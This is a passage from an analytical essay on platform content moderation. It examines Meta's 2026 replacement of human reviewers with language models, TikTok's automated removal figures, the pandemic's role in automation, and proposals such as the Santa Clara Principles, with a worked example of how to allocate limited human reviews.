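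A company that relies on users' reports needs people or software to judge them, but Meta cut human reviewers in the same year that automated removals fell. It ended its contract with Telus, a Canadian firm that had moderated for it in Barcelona since 2018. The decision affected 2,059 workers, according to the Spanish union CCOO, cited in Báo Gia Lai's *Meta cắt giảm hơn 2.000 nhân viên kiểm duyệt nội dung*, a Vietnamese article. Meta denied that it was reducing its capacity to moderate and said AI did about 90% of the work.

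### Replacing the reviewers

In March 2026, Meta announced that it would rely less on outside firms and more on advanced AI. These firms include Accenture, according to Bloomberg Law's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026). Meta said it would deploy the new systems only once they consistently did better than its current methods. It expected the change to take "the next few years" and said it would strengthen its internal workforce in the meantime.

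The change was faster than that suggests. By late June, the *Financial Times* was reporting that language models had taken over about half of Meta's requests for human review. The Decoder wrote that the company aimed to pass 90% for some types of content by the end of the year. The plan also covered ad review, according to MediaPost's *Meta To Use LLMs For Majority Of Content, Ad Review* (2026).

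This 90% target applies only to the work that would otherwise go to people, whereas the figure Meta gave in 2025 was AI's share of all moderation work. Suppose 1,000 posts need a decision and software already handles 900. People would decide 50 of the remaining 100 if language models took half, and ten if the models took 90%.

Outside contractors lost their jobs first, as Meta let their contracts expire. In the spring Meta had also announced that it would lay off about a tenth of its own workforce and move thousands of employees to new AI departments, according to heise online. By November, employees were telling the *Guardian* that some moderation teams had lost half or two-thirds of their members. One employee had tried several times to raise a problem with a team, only to find that the team no longer existed, Știrile ProTV reported.

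According to the same employee, the cuts affected both low-paid contractors and full-time staff who had handled the more complicated cases. This is the most worrying claim, because Facebook protected its most sensitive categories in 2020 by giving them to full-time employees, and Meta's plan for 2026 still depends on experts to make the hardest decisions. The employees also said that it had become much harder to find anyone who could reverse a mistake, even for people who knew someone at the company.

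Meta replied that its newest systems were more accurate on average than its reviewers, that users could appeal, and that complaints of political bias were unfounded, according to Infobae's *Empleados de Meta advierten que la IA borra publicaciones por error* (2026). The employees spoke anonymously, saw only part of the company and may have feared for their own jobs. Meta's figures come from its own unpublished tests. A higher average also doesn't establish that the systems were consistently better than reviewers, which was Meta's own condition.

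There is little outside evidence. Repro Uncensored, a group that tracks online censorship, recorded 657 incidents in 44 countries in the first half of 2026. Infobae attributes 514 of them to Meta's platforms, while some other reports attribute all 657. The group counted 210 on Meta in the whole of 2025, so even the lower figure implies a monthly rate almost five times as high. But these are only the cases that one group documented, and the number may have risen partly because more people had heard of the group. A recorded incident also does not prove that Meta made a mistake or that AI was responsible. Users reported appealing in 296 cases, and the group could document a reply in only 98 of them.

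Meta would find it harder to undo these cuts than YouTube did in 2020. Facebook sent its contractors home with pay that year, so they were still available when offices reopened. But a former Meta worker in Ireland said in the Irish Examiner's *AI bots trained to replace humans won't keep children safe online* that some contracts bar people from working for a company for six months after it makes them redundant, even through another agency. The worker also said that people on a general employment permit have six months to find a new job. Some experienced reviewers could therefore have run out of time to find work before Meta could take them back.

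### TikTok

TikTok already leaves most removals to software. The table compares third-quarter figures from Lanka Business Online's *TikTok releases Q3 2025 community guidelines enforcement report* with fourth-quarter figures.

| Videos, in millions | Jul–Sep 2025 | Oct–Dec 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Removed in total | 204.5 | 175.3 |
| Removed by automation | 186.6 | 152.6 |
| Other removals | 17.9 | 22.7 |
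| Automated share | 91% | 87% |

The automated share of removals fell between the two quarters, and removals that TikTok did not attribute to automation rose by more than 25%. Two quarters are too few to establish a trend. Even with the automated share at 91%, the remaining removals came to about 195,000 a day, a large workload for people.

TikTok restored 8.95 million videos in the third quarter, equal to 4.4% of its removals. As with YouTube's reinstatements, this percentage is closer to a minimum for the error rate than an estimate of it.

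### Why has automation lasted?

Cost is the obvious explanation. According to heise online, the *Financial Times* reported that Meta expected to save billions of dollars a year, and the newspaper's sources said the company mainly wanted to pay for its investments in AI. Meta denies this. In March, Reuters had reported that Meta planned to lay off at least a fifth of its workforce to offset the same spending. A spokesperson called that story speculative, according to RTÉ's *Meta says AI rollout will reduce reliance on external vendors*.

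Cost can't explain why YouTube recalled its reviewers in 2020 while another company let its reviewers go six years later, since software was presumably already cheaper than people in 2020. Better models can explain the difference. Older classifiers could not weigh a post against a written policy. Meta's new systems also work in languages spoken by 98% of people online, while its earlier coverage was about 80 languages. Where a platform never had reviewers who spoke a user's language, a language model may be the first part of the review process that can understand the user's post.

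If Meta cared mainly about accuracy, it would keep its specialists for the cases that models handle worst and spend some of the savings on appeals, rather than cutting expensive specialists too to save money. The employees' account is more consistent with saving money, although it comes from only a few people. Meta could answer it by publishing how many people still decide appeals and difficult cases.

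Another reason, according to Kayyali, is that platforms have put too much time and money into these systems to simply abandon them. This helps explain why Facebook would keep its new automation when its reviewers returned. It explains less about later events, because in January 2025 Meta was willing to scale back filters it had spent years building, and past spending on classifiers is no reason to dismiss the people who check them.

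Platforms have faced political pressure both to remove more content and to remove less. European laws such as the regulation on terrorist content encouraged them to automate. Zuckerberg (2025), in *More Speech, Fewer Mistakes*, complained that governments and established news media had pushed "to censor more and more". His critics thought he was giving in to pressure from the other side, and Platformer titled its article *Meta surrenders to the right on speech*. Politicians have mostly argued about how much platforms should remove, and a company can satisfy either side by changing its threshold for automated removal, so this pressure explains Meta's thresholds better than its staffing.

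### Did the pandemic cause the shift?

Platforms had begun automating content removal well before 2020. In June 2017, Google researchers published a method that made machine-learning systems easier to train, and within days the company announced new classifiers for terrorist content, Kayyali writes. By August, Google claimed that over 75% of the extremist videos it had recently removed came down before any person had flagged them. Facebook described its use of AI against such material that year as "fairly recent" and cautioned that there was no easy technical fix. A year later, Zuckerberg told the US Senate that, of the Islamic State and Al Qaeda content Facebook removed, AI had flagged 99% before anyone saw it, according to EFF.

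Much of this was detection, and people still made many of the decisions. The main effect of the pandemic was that software decided cases that would otherwise have waited for a reviewer. Hate speech on Facebook is the clearest example of a lasting effect, because the company sped up work already under way and the number of actions stayed high after its reviewers returned.

EFF wrote in 2026 that its warning had come true and that automation was now a permanent part of how platforms govern speech. EFF is right about automation in general, but the link between the 2020 emergency and Meta's 2026 cuts is much weaker. In between, YouTube and Facebook recalled their reviewers, and Meta scaled back its automated removals. The cuts also rely on language models that platforms were not yet using for this work in 2020. Without the pandemic, automated removal of hate speech would probably have grown more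 slowly, but Meta would still have had the same cheap models in 2026 and the same reasons to use them.

A yearly count since 2019 of removals that no person had reviewed would be a better test. If the number jumped in 2020 and never fell back, the pandemic deserves more of the blame.

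## What should human reviewers do once a crisis is over?

In March 2020, platforms removed posts that nobody had reviewed because their reviewers couldn't work and some posts were too harmful to leave up until reviewers could work again. Sarah Roberts, who studies commercial moderation, argued that turning off the AI tools would leave "an unusable social media platform flooded with unbearable garbage". Douek quoted this in Lawfare's *COVID-19 and Social Media Content Moderation*, an early assessment of the emergency measures.

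Douek judged the measures by proportionality, a test that courts in much of the world use to weigh the harm a speech restriction does to speakers against its benefits. American law requires the government to tailor such restrictions narrowly. That standard is hard to meet with software that everyone expects will remove some innocent posts, but private companies don't have to meet it. Douek thought the companies' removal of COVID-19 misinformation was easy to defend under proportionality, which is more flexible, because the misinformation could do great harm and the category of posts was fairly narrow.

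That conclusion covers only part of what the companies did. YouTube also let software decide more cases of suspected extremism and child endangerment, and Facebook did the same with hate speech. These categories are broader, and the harms they cover existed long before the pandemic. In these cases, the emergency argument depended mainly on the shortage of reviewers.

The Petrie-Flom Center's *Free Speech and Regulating Online COVID Misinformation* (2020) reports that Douek feared companies were acting, even on health misinformation, without the transparency, appeals and accountability that such heavy-handed moderation would normally require.

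### When the emergency argument stops working

Sometimes reviewers are available but the harm is still urgent, as in a war or after a terrorist attack. Software can then justifiably remove a suspected threat within seconds, before anyone has looked at it. The urgency doesn't justify skipping human review, because a reviewer can check the post an hour later.

Some posts can wait even while reviewers are still missing. If only ten people have seen a crude insult from last year, for example, the company can leave it up or show it to fewer people until a reviewer is free.

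Once reviewers are back and the danger has passed, a company needs a new justification for removing content without human review. During the emergency, York (2020), in *The Santa Clara Principles During COVID-19*, called the speed of the pandemic "an explanation, not an excuse". The obvious justifications afterward are that software is more accurate than people or that it costs less.

To justify automation by its accuracy, a company would have to test the software and the system it is replacing on the same posts, for every rule and language in which the software will act alone. Meta has promised to wait until its new systems consistently do better than the old ones, which is a similar standard, but outsiders can't check whether Meta meets it without seeing the tests.

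Software can also perform better than human reviewers in such a comparison because the company has made human review worse than it needs to be. Joshua Sklar, a former Facebook moderator, said he could barely see anything except the post itself, according to The Markup's *How Automated Content Moderation Works Even When It Doesn't Work* (2024). A moderator looking at one image couldn't tell if it was part of a series that spelled out a racial slur. A fair test would show reviewers the rest of the series.

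Saving money is also a legitimate reason not to have people check spam, since the money could be spent on something else. But the company keeps the savings, while its users are the ones harmed by the extra mistakes. A company that relies on this argument should therefore say how many extra mistakes it will accept and what it will do for the people affected.

### Four views of the reviewer's job

The 33 moderation professionals in Blackwell's workshops agreed that successful moderation is consistent, proactive and sensitive to context, among other things. Software is good at being consistent and proactive, while people can often supply context that it lacks. Most of the disagreement is about when a person should step in.

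Some groups want a person to decide disputable cases before the decision takes effect. Skeadas and colleagues want this for permanent bans on established accounts. In their *Declaration of principles for content and platform governance in times of crisis*, Access Now and partners (2022) want a person always to review the output of automated moderation in languages other than English, because companies have invested too little in training data for those languages. They don't specify whether that review must come before the removal.

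Waiting for a human reviewer can also harm people. In *Board Upholds Ban in First Accounts Case*, the Oversight Board found that Meta's slow review of two threats had exposed a journalist to "intolerable risk". Supporters of prior review can reply that a platform may hide a post or restrict an account in the meantime, so that only the final decision has to wait. That works if the wait is short, but a post about tonight's protest is of little use if the platform hides it for three days. Where a company has no reviewers who speak a language, requiring human review could mean no moderation in that language at all.

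EFF accepts that companies will keep using AI, and in July 2026 it made eight recommendations about its use. Software should help moderators rather than replace them, for example by flagging posts and ranking them for review. Users should be able to appeal and explain the context, and human moderators should decide those appeals promptly. Companies should disclose when and how they use automation, audit it regularly for bias, publish assessments of how their moderation affects human rights, and hold outside contractors to the same standards. Governments should not mandate automated moderation, even indirectly, or dictate design choices to favour or disfavour particular speech.

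These recommendations build on the Santa Clara Principles, which civil-society groups and academics issued in 2018. Twelve major companies, including Facebook and Google, have endorsed the principles. The groups revised them in 2020 and 2021, partly because platforms had expanded automation and some had suspended appeals during the pandemic, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *The Santa Clara Principles on Transparency and Accountability in Content Moderation*.

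The revised principles are more permissive than EFF's first recommendation. They let a company use software to remove posts and suspend accounts without human review if the company has "sufficiently high confidence" in the software's accuracy. But any appeal must go to someone who took no part in the original decision and who knows the relevant language and culture. That person must consider any new information, and the company must explain the result.

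Appeals correct only the mistakes that users contest, and few users appeal. The principles also give no number for "sufficiently high", so a company could choose 90% or 99%. Under the principles, though, companies should publish accuracy figures by language and category, and report how many mistakes they reversed without an appeal. The principles also encourage outside audits. A company that did all this would find many mistakes that no user had contested, but it would need people to do much more than decide appeals.

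Meta says its experts write the rules for its AI enforcement, train and evaluate the models, and make the highest-risk decisions, such as those on appeals against account bans. It argues that AI helps it apply human judgement more consistently across billions of posts and can add capacity in any language as needed. A company can't hire fluent reviewers that quickly when violence breaks out somewhere it has few staff.

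Someone has to recognise which cases are grave, which is difficult. Nothing marked the Al-Shifa hospital video as grave, although it may have been evidence of a war crime. Meta could catch more such cases by also sending human reviewers a random sample of the decisions its software is most confident about.

**Human reviewers should mainly measure how accurate the software is.** Agarwal and colleagues describe a system in which software decides nearly every case unless the law requires a person, and people sample the decisions to estimate how many were wrong. Appeals provide an outside check because users, not the company's measurement team, decide when to complain. The less accurate the software, the sooner reversals show that the company has missed its accuracy target.

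A company could set a target so lax that it never fails, so the paper suggests making it publish the target it uses internally and explain any change. The authors would also report a group of removals as "uninformative", rather than clean, if too few users could appeal for the test to detect a breach. They acknowledge that the method gives less protection to people in groups that rarely appeal.

But measuring mistakes doesn't necessarily reduce them. Agarwal and colleagues cite a 2019 study of the US Board of Veterans' Appeals, where 5–10% of draft opinions were randomly selected for quality review. The review had no appreciable effect on how often cases came back after a further appeal. Veterans' claims are very different from social media posts, but a platform could make the same mistake of running an audit and then changing nothing. Still, a company needs to know where the mistakes are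 to send its reviewers to the right cases.

### How to spend 6,000 reviews

Suppose in one day a platform's software flags 8,000 posts as spam and 8,000 as hate speech, and proposes 3,000 account bans. Audits show that 1% of the spam flags, 40% of the hate-speech flags and 5% of the proposed bans are wrong. Reviewers can check 6,000 items before the decisions take effect, and they correct 90% of the errors they see. The table counts only wrongful removals and bans.

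| How the reviewers spend their time | Posts wrongly removed | Accounts wrongly banned |
|---|---|---|
| No review | 3,280 | 150 |
| All 6,000 checks on hate speech | 1,120 | 150 |
| Every ban first, then hate speech | 2,200 | 15 |
| 500 bans of established accounts first, then hate speech | 1,300 | 60 |

If the reviewers spend all their time on hate speech, they see 2,400 errors and correct 2,160. If they cover every ban first, they save 135 accounts but have only 3,000 checks left for hate speech, so the platform wrongly removes 1,080 more posts, or eight for every account saved. Covering every ban first is better only if one wrongful ban outweighs eight wrongly removed posts.

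It clearly does for a family that runs its business through the account, but perhaps not for someone who opened an account yesterday and has posted nothing. The last row therefore shows the effect of checking established accounts first. It assumes that 500 of the proposed bans affect such accounts and that these include 100 of the 150 mistakes. Checking those 500 bans would mean only two more wrongly removed posts for each account saved, compared with 20 for the other 2,500 bans.

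The software should keep handling spam. If reviewers spent all 6,000 checks on it, they would correct only 54 mistakes. Relying on appeals alone would also be a poor use of the reviewers. If one in twenty people appealed when the software wrongly removed their posts as hate speech, reviewers would restore 144 posts out of 3,200.

The example leaves out rule-breaking content that reviewers wrongly clear. If they cleared one real violation in ten, reviewing every ban first would let 285 accounts escape a deserved ban. Some of those accounts could belong to scammers who go on to steal from people, so a platform should count that harm too. Reviewers who tend to accept the machine's suggestion would also correct fewer errors under any of these plans.

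During a pandemic, the limit of 6,000 checks may be unavoidable. Afterwards, it depends on how much the company chooses to spend. The professional reviewers in Levi and colleagues' study cost about 65 cents a video. At that price, checking the other 13,000 items would cost $8,450 a day and leave only 328 wrongly removed posts and 15 wrongful bans. Correcting one mistake would cost about $1.80 for hate speech, $14 for bans and $72 for spam. A company could reasonably refuse to pay $72 to save a harmless post from the spam filter, but refusing to pay $14 to save someone's account would be much harder to defend, even if a proper review of a ban took ten times as long and raised the cost to $144.

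### Rules for ending emergency measures

Emergency measures need an end date or a clear condition for ending. Meta's rules on COVID-19 misinformation had such a condition, and it worked. In 2023 the Oversight Board accepted the rules for as long as the global health emergency lasted, but told Meta to start reassessing the 80 claims it was removing. Meta later dropped the rules in the United States and other countries that no longer considered the pandemic a national emergency, as Engadget's *Meta rolls back COVID-19 misinformation rules in many countries* reported. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, had argued that keeping the exceptional rules indefinitely would make emergencies a way of changing platform policy.

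Governments announced the end of the pandemic emergency, but only a company can say when it has enough reviewers again. Lower thresholds for automated removal should therefore expire, perhaps after 30 days, unless the company publishes a reason for renewing them and a new estimate of the error rate. After the attack of 7 October 2023, a 30-day limit would have required Meta to reconsider its thresholds on 6 November, around the time that getting information out of Gaza was becoming the bigger problem, and again on 6 December.

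A fixed end date could also come while violence is still severe, so the company should be able to renew the measures. Access Now and partners recommend winding measures down gradually as a conflict becomes less intense, and telling users about each change. A company could restore its thresholds one category at a time, starting with the categories where audits find the most mistakes.

Human review before any permanent penalty is a good rule to keep after the crisis. YouTube and Twitter adopted partial versions in 2020, and the allocation example suggests that reviewers could handle the workload if the company exempts accounts that spammers create in bulk. The rule has two loopholes. Software could issue several unreviewed strikes that add up to a ban, so the reviewer should check every strike that counts towards the ban. A "temporary" restriction could also last for months, so it should lapse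 if nobody reviews it by a deadline. Skeadas and colleagues cite strong evidence that removing rule-breaking posts makes users less likely to offend again, so many cases need never reach a permanent penalty.

Companies should also review what they removed during the crisis. Spending a minute on each of the 11.4 million videos that YouTube took down in the second quarter of 2020 would take about 190,000 hours, or a year's work for 100 people. Checking a random sample from each category first would take much less time. The company could then run a newer model over the categories with the most mistakes and have people review the cases where its result differs from the original decision. This would miss mistakes that both models make, but it would still help users who never appealed. A restored news video may have lost most of its audience, but restoring it would also clear any strike its owner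 received for it.

Reviewers can do none of this if the company has deleted the posts. Access Now and partners want platforms to keep what they remove in a crisis for three years, stored outside the conflict area, and to give international courts and UN investigators access through a secure system. They would exclude national police forces from that system, since a government might use the archive to find its critics. Keeping so much personal material is also risky, so companies should limit who can open it. York asked only for a transparency report devoted to COVID-19 moderation, which would at least show how much each company removed.

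Random audits should continue during the emergency, even though they take reviewers away from urgent work. In the allocation example, reviewers could check 100 random spam removals to tell whether the error rate was still near 1% or had risen to 10%. Moving those 100 checks from hate speech would leave about 35 more posts wrongly removed that day, but learning that a filter has gone wrong is worth that harm. Facebook instead cut back on measurement in 2020.

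Companies should keep a reserve of reviewers who can work securely from home. In 2020, home review raised problems of privacy and mental health. Douek's article also mentions the problem of access to the necessary equipment and software, which a company can arrange in advance. The company can give home reviewers mostly text, such as suspected hate speech and appeals against bans, and keep small offices with well-spaced desks open for reviewing images of abuse. The reserve reviewers should do some reviewing in ordinary times so that they know the current rules.

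The reserve of human reviewers needn't be large. At a minute each, 6,000 checks would take 13 people one working day. A reserve is also less important than it was in 2020, because language models can give a second opinion when people are unavailable. But the next emergency could be a fault in the models. A company that had dismissed its reviewers would then have to leave the faulty software running or switch it off with nobody to take over.
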